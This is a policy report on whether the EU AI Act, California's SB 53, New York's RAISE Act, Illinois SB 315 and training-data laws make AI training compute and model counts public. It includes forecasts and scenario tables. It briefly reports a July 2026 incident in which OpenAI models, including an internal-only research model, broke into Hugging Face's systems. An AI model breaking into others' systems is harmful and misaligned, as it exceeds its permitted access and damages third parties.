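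The right of access also covers only existing documents, so a requester cannot make the Commission calculate a yearly average that it has not already prepared. A requester can ask for a notification with the sensitive parts blacked out, but the compute total is likely to be one of those parts. Trend data is therefore more likely to become public through a Commission decision to publish it than through an outsider's request.

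### Which models the duties miss

Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission treats all versions from one pre-training run as the same model, so this extension can also cover later releases. A company could release an upgrade under a new name in late 2026 and still have until August 2027 to comply, if the upgrade comes from the same pre-training run as a model that was on the market before the 2025 date. The Commission confirms that the transition period may apply to a release "happening now".

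The missing models therefore likely include some that people still use heavily, as well as older ones needed to show a trend. By Epoch AI's count, more than 30 models had already passed 10^25 FLOP when notifications began in August 2025. Companies may fill part of that gap by complying late, but they are unlikely to document models they have withdrawn by then.

The Act's duties may not cover models that a company uses only internally. They apply to models placed on the EU market, meaning models first supplied there for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity. On a plain reading, a model that never leaves the company has not been supplied to anyone. The Act also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

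The Commission takes a broader view in its guidelines, which count a model as placed on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that companies cannot assume that models they keep in-house fall outside the Act. The essay starts from a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reported that a research model available only inside the company had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in.

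The Commission's reading seems strong for a model that runs part of a commercial service, such as one that screens customers' accounts. It is weaker for a model that only helps researchers design the next model, because the company can call that use research and development. Until the Court of Justice rules on the point, a developer can reasonably argue that it need not notify the Commission of a model used only in this way.

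The gap in compute data widens when a company uses an internal model as a teacher. A company might train a very large model, never release it, and use its outputs to train a smaller model for sale. It must count the compute used to generate those outputs, unless they are public, but not the compute used to train the teacher. If the teacher also falls outside the Act, the company's largest training run would appear in no EU figure. A trend based on the remaining reports could flatten while spending on training kept rising.

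The Act's geographic limits leave a smaller gap. The Act covers foreign companies that place models on the EU market, including the large American and Chinese developers that sell there. A developer can avoid its requirements for a model by clearly excluding the EU from that model's distribution.

### How the duties have worked so far

For the first year, the Commission supervised providers' duties but had no power to enforce them. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* page, the AI Office received information from providers that year and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them about how they handled systemic risks. Most of the relevant providers had signed the Code of Practice. The Commission had described notification as one of the simpler duties and told companies to comply without further delay, so it has probably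 received compute estimates for at least some models.

*EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, March 2026) reported an official's complaint that larger providers had hesitated to share information, even through the mandatory public summary of training data, while some smaller ones had been forthcoming. The official did not single out compute, but if larger providers were also reluctant to report it, the early reports would contain the least information about the companies at the frontier.

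The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Under Article 91, it can request the documentation providers must keep and any further information it needs to assess compliance. It can also seek access to a model for testing, require changes, restrict or recall a model, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can fine providers for incorrect or misleading answers too. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, had stressed beforehand that requests for information would become mandatory in August, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The article also reports that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety.

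The AI Office used its new power quickly, sending its first formal requests on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU, describes them in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI). Each letter was titled "Simple request for information", which Mätzler found misleading. The AI Office expected companies to have already checked whether their models met the criteria for general-purpose AI and systemic risk, and to have drafted their documentation. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions.

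On 1 September the Commission confirmed that it had written to more than 30 providers, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web. Some requests concerned the safety of the most advanced models. Others concerned copyright and transparency, and went particularly to companies that had not joined the voluntary dialogues or had not published a training-data summary.

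It is unclear whether the AI Office asked for compute totals. It would have had good reason to, since a provider can hardly show that it checked the systemic-risk criterion without estimating its training compute. If the AI Office did ask, it may now hold figures on a common form from a large part of the industry, which BIS never had. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* also describes a secure channel, which BIS lacked, for people working with providers to report suspected violations. An employee who knew that a company had understated its training compute could use it, although the AI Office also treats these reports as confidential.

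The Commission does not appear to have published any compute figure it received from a provider, either for a single model or in aggregate. The Act requires it to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but not their compute totals. The compute figures it has published are its own estimates for eight models with around a billion parameters each, which it included in the annex to the guidelines to justify its 10^23 threshold. It based at least two of those estimates on the models' public documentation, but did not name the models or their developers.

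## The EU's public list of models with systemic risk as a trend signal

The AI Act keeps compute totals confidential, but Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish and update a list of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Since most models enter that class by exceeding 10^25 FLOP, the list could provide an official count of large models. As of autumn 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published the list.

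### Whether the list exists

The European Commission's page on Article 52, as it stood in October 2026, reproduces the duty to publish the list but links only to the guidelines on providers' obligations. The Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, which collects the main documents for providers, does not link to the list either. Its *General FAQ* explains how a model enters and leaves the systemic-risk class without mentioning a list. The Commission may have published one elsewhere, but a public list that readers cannot find from these pages would be of little use.

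The European Commission can publish lists promptly when it wants to. On 30 July 2026, when it announced the start of enforcement, it published the names of more than 180 organisations that had signed a code on the transparency of AI-generated content. The AI Office must also have some working idea of which models belong in the systemic-risk class, because, as Mätzler reports, it sent their providers additional questions in August.

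Article 52(6) gives no deadline for the first list and does not specify what an entry must contain. It also makes publication subject to the protection of intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets. These protections are a weak reason to publish nothing, since the name of a model that anyone can buy access to is not a secret, but they are a better reason to leave out models still in training. Providers have to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, which may be months before its release, so listing it immediately could reveal their plans to rivals. The Commission could avoid this by listing each model when it is released.

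*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a Commission press briefing on 11 September about incidents involving OpenAI's agents. Citing the German technology site heise, the article reports that the Commission would not comment on which model versions were available in the EU. A list with names and dates would contain much the same information.

### What names, providers and dates would add

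An official list would help settle which releases count as separate models. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) describes how AIAL, an Irish research group, tried to work out which models needed a public training-data summary. The researchers found a summary for OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Luna but none for GPT 5.6 Sol. They could not tell whether OpenAI had built Sol on Luna, in which case one summary might cover both, and they had to judge for themselves that both models posed systemic risk. The Commission could have answered both questions by listing the two models together or separately.

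The providers' names would show how many companies train models at this scale, and whether the Chinese developers that sell in Europe are among them. The European Commission gives no figure, referring only to "the limited number of providers of the most advanced models".

Listing a model because of its compute would also officially confirm that its training used at least 10^25 FLOP. Maintainers of public compute datasets could use that minimum to correct estimates that were too low. This would help most with mid-sized models, because it is uncertain whether they exceed the threshold. Few people would learn anything new about the largest models, since GPT-4 had already reached the threshold in 2023.

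A trend series based on the date each model was listed, rather than the date of notification or release, would partly reflect how quickly officials worked.

### What a count leaves out

A list of names gives no sizes, so Grok 4 would look the same as a model that had barely passed the threshold.

Some listed models may not have passed the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, using criteria in an annex to the Act. According to the Commission's answers to stakeholders, factors such as a model's autonomy or its use of tools can be decisive. Unless the list gave the reason for each entry, readers could not assume that any given model had passed the threshold.

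Other models may pass the threshold and later come off the list. A provider can rebut the presumption of systemic risk by showing that its model's capabilities do not match those of the most advanced models. If the Commission accepts the argument, the model is no longer classified as having systemic risk from that point on.

This argument should become easier to make as the threshold ages, because the most advanced models keep improving. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP would have been near the frontier in 2023, but that is only a twenty-fifth of the compute used to train Grok 4. If many providers of such models made the argument successfully, the count could level off while training compute kept growing, and someone who saw only the list could mistake this for a slowdown.

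Designated models can also leave the list, since their providers may ask for a reassessment after six months. The article does not specify whether a model stays on the list after its provider withdraws it from sale. Readers would therefore need dated copies of the list or a record of removals to count how many models joined in a given year.

The count is also likely to jump in August 2027, when the extension for older models runs out. Older models still on sale in Europe could join the list at about the same time, some of them years after they were trained.

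### From a count to a growth rate

Suppose the Commission solved all these problems and published a clean count of models above 10^25 FLOP. To turn that into a growth rate for training compute, an analyst would have to assume how the two are related. A simple assumption is that the number of models varies as the largest run's compute raised to some power a:

number of models above the threshold ∝ (compute of the largest run)^a

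Rearranged, this gives the growth that a rising count implies:

growth of the largest run = (growth of the count)^(1/a)

If the count triples in a year, the largest run grew threefold if a is 1, or ninefold if a is 0.5. The recent rate is about fivefold a year, so the first would be a marked slowdown and the second a sharp acceleration. The list contains nothing that would help the analyst tell which is right.

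Forecasts can help here because they include both counts and compute. The median scenario in Epoch AI's May 2025 projection assumes that the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year until 2030. The number of notable models above 10^26 FLOP rises from 10 at the start of 2026 to about 30 a year later, so *a* is about 0.72. The number then roughly doubles each year, reaching 235 after three more years, and *a* falls to about 0.45. An analyst who kept using the 2026 value of *a* would conclude from the later doublings that compute growth had slowed to about 2.6-fold a year, although it stays at 4.6-fold in the scenario.

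The exponent falls because of how model sizes are distributed below the largest run. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, found that developers as a group use about ten times as much compute on models ten times as large, which implies a similar number of models in each tenfold band of size. If each band has 15 new models a year, then 15 new models exceed the threshold in a year when the largest run is ten times the threshold, 30 when it is a hundred times, and 45 when it is a thousand times. The largest run's compute grows tenfold at each step, but the annual number of models first doubles and then rises by only half.

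The count can also grow quickly when spending on the largest run has stopped rising. Epoch AI ran a conservative and an aggressive scenario alongside its median one:

| Scenario | Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | Models above 10^26 FLOP, start of 2027 | Models above 10^26 FLOP, 2030 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | About 10 | 61 | About 6-fold |
| Median | $200 billion | About 30 | 235 | About 8-fold |
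| Aggressive | $1 trillion | About 80 | 528 | About 7-fold |

In the conservative scenario, investment in the largest cluster levels off after companies finish the clusters already under construction. The number of models still rises about sixfold in three years, because chips deliver more computation per dollar and developers keep releasing models. The aggressive scenario, with more than thirty times the investment, produces almost the same proportional increase. The scenarios also differ in how many models developers release each year, so they do not isolate the effect of spending. But they suggest that the number of models is a better indicator of the size of the boom than the rate at which that number grows.

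### Two forecasts and how they have fared

Epoch AI first projected the compute of the largest training run from spending on hardware, the computing speed each dollar buys, and the length of the run. It then assumed that the compute of other models would be distributed below that of the largest much as it was from 2010 to 2024, with an adjustment for the number of models near the frontier. It drew a projected number of models at random from that distribution and counted those above each threshold. In the median scenario, total releases grow by 18% a year from 2025 onward.

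Kumar and Manning started from the total compute available for AI. One source put its growth at 3.4-fold a year, and historical training data suggested 6.3-fold. They gave the lower figure three times the weight, which produced a median of 4.1-fold. For 2025 and 2026, they assigned 40% of the compute to training released models, and for the following two years, 30%. They then divided this training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023.

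The forecast started from about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26 in April 2025. It projected 165 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028 (90% interval 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 (90% interval 45 to 148). The count above the lower threshold therefore grows about 1.6-fold a year, and the count above the higher one about 2.7-fold. Both counts come from the same forecast of compute, so the growth rate depends heavily on which threshold the legislator chose.

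Epoch AI's median forecast implies about 120 models above 10^26 FLOP at the start of 2029, assuming steady growth between its published figures. That is about 50% more than Kumar and Manning's median, but well within their interval. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because both forecasts draw on Epoch AI's dataset of notable models. The dataset omits many models below the frontier. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models likely to be above 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 met its criteria for notability.

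It is too early to judge either forecast. Epoch AI's count of more than 30 models above 10^25 in June 2025 is close to Kumar and Manning's starting point, so it is a weak test of their forecast. No later count on the same basis appears to be public. Epoch AI projects about 30 models above 10^26 at the start of 2027, but the developers of the models most likely to qualify do not publish compute totals. An estimate that could be wrong by a factor of three may not settle whether a model is above the threshold.

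An EU list could be used to check the 10^25 FLOP forecast without relying on Epoch AI's estimates, but it would need adjusting first. Kumar and Manning warn that their numbers do not translate directly into the number of models the Act covers, partly because some models are available only outside the EU. They were also unsure whether image and video generators would count as general-purpose AI, though the Commission's later guidelines indicate that they can. The list could not be used to check forecasts for 10^26 FLOP, because the Act has no threshold there.

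### Raising the threshold

The Act requires the Commission to adjust the 10^25 threshold when technological developments make it necessary. The Commission can do this through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, without asking legislators to reopen the law. JRC (2025) lists a study of training compute thresholds among six expert reports prepared to help implement the Act.

Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update to the threshold. Tens of models were expected to pass it within months, but the Commission had not committed to changing it. In May, a European Commission page described the threshold as "currently under review". In August, the Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* still listed it among the parts of the Act that the Commission may adapt, and no change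 appears to have followed.

One reason to raise the threshold is that the Act intends it to identify models that match the most advanced ones, and each year it captures more that don't. Raising it would also reduce the AI Office's workload. If Kumar and Manning's median is right, the office could have well over a hundred models to supervise by the end of 2028, and it had 40 people working on AI safety in 2026. Epoch AI similarly concluded that regulators would have to cope with many more models or raise their thresholds.

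But a model can fall well behind the frontier and still be capable of serious harm. Providers whose models plainly pose no systemic risk can already use the rebuttal procedure, which lets officials examine each model before releasing it from the stricter rules. These reviews take staff time, so the procedure becomes less practical as more models exceed the threshold. Raising the threshold and designating dangerous smaller models seems the better use of a small office, provided the Commission is willing to use its power to designate.

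Any change to the threshold would disrupt a trend series. Suppose the Commission raised it to 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2028. On Kumar and Manning's median figures, the number of models above the threshold would immediately drop from 165 to 81, even though no training run had become smaller. New models between 10^25 and 10^26 would no longer appear unless the Commission designated them. Nobody could work out earlier counts above 10^26 from the old lists alone, because the entries would not show which models had passed that level.

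If the AI Office had kept the compute totals, it could repair the break by recounting earlier models against the new threshold. It could avoid most of the problem by publishing the order of magnitude of each model's training compute. Readers could then count models above 10^25, 10^26 and 10^27 separately, whatever the legal threshold was. Providers that use the Code of Practice's form already record the order of magnitude for national authorities. Some developers would probably object to publishing it, but a tenfold range reveals much less than a total.

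Kumar and Manning also examined a relative threshold, which would cover every model trained with at least one-tenth of the compute of the largest run to date. It would capture a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, so the AI Office's workload would be fairly stable. The count would not measure growth, since it would stay roughly flat however fast compute rose. But developers would need to know the threshold, and publishing it would reveal the size of the largest run. Even if the Commission rounded the figure to protect that run's developer, yearly updates would track the growth of the largest run more closely than a list of names could.

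## What US state frontier AI laws make public about training scale

California, New York and Illinois regulate developers of the largest AI models, using a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's. None of the three laws requires developers to publish a compute figure or report one to the state. Developers need the figure only to work out whether the law covers them.

Governor Newsom signed the first of these laws, California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025 and described it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. It has applied since January 2026. In New York, Governor Hochul signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026),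 and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing one core template.

### Which developers the laws cover

GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), which reproduces California's enacted text, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. A company that has trained or started to train a frontier model is a frontier developer, and it is a "large" one if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same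 compute and revenue tests.

Developers must count the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification they apply to an earlier model toward the total. If a company used 8 × 10^25 operations to train a base model and another 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the result would be a frontier model at 1.1 × 10^26, although neither stage passes the threshold on its own. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had not settled whether later training counts in its 2024 proposal.

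The state laws also do not specify whether a combined multiplication and addition counts as one operation or two, which could by itself decide whether a model near the threshold is covered. Nor do they mention the computation used to generate synthetic training data, which the European Commission counts if the data is private. Two companies with identical training runs could therefore reach different conclusions about whether they have a frontier model, and neither would have to disclose its calculation.

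Under the California and New York laws, a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. The Illinois law omits this wording. A company that lightly fine-tuned someone else's open model that was already above 10^26 FLOP would probably fall outside the California and New York laws, but could arguably fall under the Illinois one.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
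|---|---|---|---|
| Compute test | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Revenue test for large developers | More than $500 million | Same | Same |
| Main duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | Registration in January 2027; frameworks and audits in January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
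| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| State's first report on incidents | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |
| Must anyone publish a compute figure? | No | No | No |

### What developers publish and what only officials see

A large frontier developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it manages catastrophic risk. The laws define catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack without human oversight. The framework must cover ten subjects, none of which is training scale. They include how the developer decides that a model's abilities are dangerous, how it secures unreleased weights and how it responds to incidents.

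Frontier developers of any size must also publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report gives the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and the results, and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. The report doesn't include the size of the training run, which a trend chart needs along with the release date.

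New York and California require nearly identical frameworks and transparency reports. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* calls them identical, but New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject in the framework, while California requires only a description of their approach.

Developers may redact trade secrets from these documents, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing the information itself. They must also keep the unredacted version for five years. Compute is not a required item, so a company can leave it out without marking the omission. If it were required, readers could at least see that a company had withheld it.

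Large developers also send officials summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to officials, such as an injury caused by loss of control over a model. The incident form covers the date, why the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use.

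These summaries could tell officials about a large unreleased model, which the EU's duties may not cover. The public would not see them, because each of the three laws exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from public-records requests. California and Illinois also exempt reports from employees, and Illinois exempts unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers. New York's exemption for internal-use summaries cites the section on published documents instead of the one on the summaries, apparently a drafting error. Even a successful request would probably not produce a compute figure, because developers don't have to include one in any of these reports.

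### What outsiders can infer

From January 2027, a large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois. The statement identifies the company, its offices, its major owners and its contacts. Both states must publish a list of the companies that have filed. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* reproduces New York's version of this requirement.

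A company's name on the list will mean that it has trained, or begun to train, at least one model above 10^26 FLOP, but the list will not identify the model. If Google files, for example, readers will have official confirmation that some Google model qualifies, but they will not know whether it is Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026), Gemini 3.7 Flash (August), or a model that Google has never released. They will also not know whether its training used 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP or fifty times as much.

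A company's absence will be harder to interpret. The company may have no model of that size, too little revenue or no relevant activity in the state, or it may have ignored the duty to file. In both states, the specific penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus the unpaid share of the state's costs. That is a small sum for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

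Counting the names each year would not produce a useful trend either. A company that used 10^26 FLOP for its largest run in 2025 and kept up with fivefold annual growth would reach 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 2027, but would still be one name on the list. Another company might appear because its revenue had passed $500 million, years after its first large training run, so the count could rise quickly even if training runs stayed the same size.

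A published framework is weaker evidence than a registration, because a company can adopt one before it has trained a model above the threshold, or without ever training one. California's and New York's legislatures both found that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April, for example, continues a series that began before any of these laws existed.

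The duty to publish a transparency report applies to a particular model, so a report known to be required would confirm that a named and dated model had passed 10^26 FLOP, much as an EU list would at 10^25. But readers cannot tell a required report from a voluntary one unless the developer labels it, because all three laws accept a system card or model card as the report, and large developers also publish cards for their smaller models.

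A missing report is also poor evidence that a model is small. The civil penalties for failing to publish apply only to large frontier developers, so a frontier developer with less revenue must publish a transparency report but faces no penalty under these provisions if it doesn't.

### Transparency reports from 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not appear to have included a compute total, or even a range, in the cards for their 2026 models. They disclose much more than the law requires on other subjects, especially safety testing.

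Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 compares the models with earlier ones on cyberattack tests, and links to the company's Frontier Compliance Framework and a redacted risk report from August 2026. A reader can learn a good deal about what Anthropic thinks the models can do, but nothing about the size of the training run. The company was no more open about the preceding models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists their parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed.

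OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra also omits training scale. OpenAI gave a GPU count at the launch, but no state law required it to. The only information about scale it had to publish was the token range in the summary required by EU law.

Google's model cards name the hardware but are difficult to use because they refer readers to one another. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* says the model is based on Gemini 3 Pro and refers readers to that model's card for the architecture, training data and hardware. The *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* identifies the hardware as TPUs, Google's own AI chips, and describes their advantages in general terms. This is far too little information for a hardware-based estimate of training compute.

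Gemini 3.1 Pro builds on Gemini 3 Pro, and the state laws count later training toward the same total, so its total includes the computation Google used to train the earlier model. If Gemini 3 Pro passed 10^26 FLOP, Gemini 3.1 Pro did too, however little computation the upgrade used. A count of transparency reports could therefore include the same large training run several times. The European Commission's rule of one model per pre-training run avoids this.

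Training dates are almost as hard to find. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card gives no training date, only a knowledge cutoff of March 2026, the date of the model's most recent training information. Google warns that in some subjects the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025, as it does for the rest of the Gemini 3 family. Some training must therefore have taken place in March 2026 or later, and the gap between the dates suggests that Google updated an older base model. Neither date shows when the main training run began or how much computation the update took.

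Developers can also withdraw what they disclose voluntarily. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, describes an outside review that found Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about contaminated training data. A company that published its compute totals without a legal duty to do so could also stop, which would end that public data series.

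### What the states will publish themselves

From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report with anonymised and aggregated information about the safety incidents it has reviewed. The attorney general must do the same for reports from employees. Neither report is well suited to compute statistics. The office could only group incidents by model size if it had the sizes, which the incident form does not collect.

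Even the incident counts could become incomplete. The office may accept a federal reporting system as equivalent to its own, and developers could then comply by reporting under that system without sending anything to California. New York allows the same substitution but requires developers to send the state copies.

The third of California's yearly reports is more relevant to training compute. By 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. To judge whether 10^26 FLOP is still the right threshold for frontier models, it would need some idea of how many models have passed that level, and by how much. It could publish a count or a chart in its report to the legislature. The law expressly bars trade secrets from the reports on incidents and employees' disclosures, but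 has no such provision for this one.

However, SB 53 does not give the department the power to demand compute totals, although it requires the department to consider input from academics, industry and others. The department would probably have to rely on voluntary submissions or on a public compute dataset such as Epoch AI's, as BIS did when it justified its own threshold in 2024. A state report based on such a dataset might carry more authority than the dataset itself, but it would contain no new information.

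The department must also consider whether people other than the developer could verify that a definition applies. A compute threshold is hard for them to verify while training totals are secret. The department could recommend a different test, perhaps based on revenue or spending, but this would remove the small amount of information about compute that the laws now reveal. It could instead recommend that developers disclose enough to make the current test checkable, which would also improve trend data.

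New York has the broadest powers of the three. The RAISE Act creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services, and disclosure statements must contain whatever information that office requires. Section 1429 also lets the office consider additional reporting or publication requirements if it determines they would promote safety and transparency. From 2028, the office's annual report may include any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, unless this would compromise trade secrets or security. The office could therefore use a registration form or a regulation to collect compute totals from every large developer, and publish a count of models in each tenfold band of compute.

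Developers would have grounds to object, because the examples in section 1429 (information gathered after incidents, plans for sharing information and copies of frameworks) are all closer to safety practice than a compute total is. But the legislature used compute to decide which models are dangerous enough to regulate, so it would be odd to call the figure irrelevant to safety. The Act's records exemption covers only incident reports and internal-use summaries, so companies that wanted to keep compute filings confidential would have to rely on the general protection for trade secrets in New York's public-records law, unless the office wrote a new rule.

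Illinois's Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security can likewise decide what information goes into a disclosure statement, and its annual report may include anything it considers relevant to frontier model safety. But the Illinois Act has no equivalent of section 1429, so a demand for compute totals would have a weaker legal basis than in New York.

In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) identify the annual audit as the main way Illinois goes further than the other two states. From January 2028, each large developer must hire an independent third party to check its compliance with the duties on frameworks, transparency reports and related matters. The auditor may see unredacted documents, but the developer can forbid copying or require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the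 auditor's report and a summary of its findings within 30 days of receiving it.

The published report must describe the audit's methods, the kinds of information reviewed, any material failures to comply and the developer's internal controls. It need not include a compute figure, even though the auditor might well have to examine compute totals to check that the developer had issued a transparency report for every model above the threshold. Illinois also requires large developers to provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which would make a compute field easy to collect and compare if the legislature added one.

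### Whether compute should have been included

The laws' supporters had other purposes. Mary Edly-Allen, the senator behind Illinois's SB 315, describes it in the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* as a way to put safeguards in place before a preventable catastrophe. Governor Pritzker argued at the signing that the alternative was to let a few companies evade accountability, the Daily Herald reported. California's legislature wanted developers to disclose how they manage serious risks and to report incidents promptly, without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

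For those purposes, a threshold only has to select the right companies. Knowing that a model took 3 × 10^26 FLOP rather than 2 × 10^26 would not help an official judge whether its weights were secure or whether the developer had tested it properly. Compute totals are also commercially sensitive, so legislators had some reason to avoid a dispute over disclosing them.

But keeping training scale hidden makes the laws harder to enforce. If a company releases a model without a transparency report, a journalist or a rival cannot tell whether it has broken the law, because they don't know whether the model passed 10^26 FLOP. State officials may not know either, since no routine report gives them the figure. The review that Simula describes suggests that Anthropic's system card overstates how verifiable its contents are, and readers can check even less when the law's basic test depends on an unpublished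 number.

California's legislature also found that the public needed "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" from frontier developers. A compute total counted by a common method would fit that description better than most of what the law requires. The law's supporters have a good case that safety oversight doesn't need an exact figure. Leaving out the order of magnitude is harder to defend, because publishing it would let outsiders check, in most cases, whether the law covered a model.

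### Attempts in Congress to override the state laws

Congress could override these laws before New York's and Illinois's have produced much information. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would override state laws for three years. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, the bill would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" and require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's objection that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

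Obernolte and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, with Trahan among the cosponsors. The bill would set uniform national standards for transparency, independent audits and incident reporting to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would require model cards, so its value as a source of compute data would depend largely on what those cards had to contain.

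In September, senators were working on a separate proposal that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, citing Reuters.

None of these proposals appears to have become law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, two days after the RAISE Act takes effect, and members will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. SB 53 states that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. The state laws do not produce compute figures, so overriding them would not interrupt an existing data series, but it could end New York's power to start one.

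## Public training-data disclosures as evidence of dataset size

The number of training tokens is one of the two inputs to the 6 × N × D formula, and two laws require developers to publish information about it. The AI Act has required a public training-data summary since August 2025, and California's AB 2013 has required similar documentation since January 2026. Developers post these documents themselves, so no official has to decide whether to release them. But both laws accept very rough dataset sizes, because legislators mainly wanted people to know where training data comes from.

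### What California requires

AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* reproduces the law as Governor Newsom signed it in September 2024. Developers must post documentation about training data on their websites before making a generative AI system, or a substantially modified version, available to Californians. Retraining and fine-tuning count as substantial modification if they materially change what the system does or how well it performs. The requirement also applies to systems released since 1 January 2022.

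The documentation must include a "high-level summary" of the datasets covering twelve subjects, including their sources, copyright status and any personal information they contain. The third subject is the number of data points, which developers may give "in general ranges", with estimates for datasets that keep changing. AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)* shows that the legislature amended the section in 2025 but kept this wording.

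The law does not define a data point or limit how wide a reported range may be. A developer could count tokens, documents or images. If a web page averages 1,000 tokens, a trillion tokens of text is a billion pages, so two companies with the same dataset could correctly report numbers that differ by a factor of 1,000. Developers must also give the dates when they first used the datasets, which would help place the datasets on a timeline.

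AB 2013 has no compute or revenue threshold, so it covers small companies as well as the frontier developers. It exempts three kinds of system:

- those whose sole purpose is to help ensure security and integrity
- those whose sole purpose is to operate aircraft in the national airspace
- those developed for national security, military or defence purposes and available only to a federal body

The law has no exemption for trade secrets. According to the law firm Davis+Gilbert, it also sets no penalty and no specific means of enforcement.

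### What developers have posted in California

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems on a single page. It describes the size of the datasets as "trillions of tokens" of text, images, audio and audiovisual content combined. That phrase gives neither a number nor a range, and could mean two trillion tokens or several hundred trillion. The page gives one starting date for data collection (about 2018) and one for the first use of the datasets (2021). A reader cannot tell from it whether OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more data than a model from 2022.

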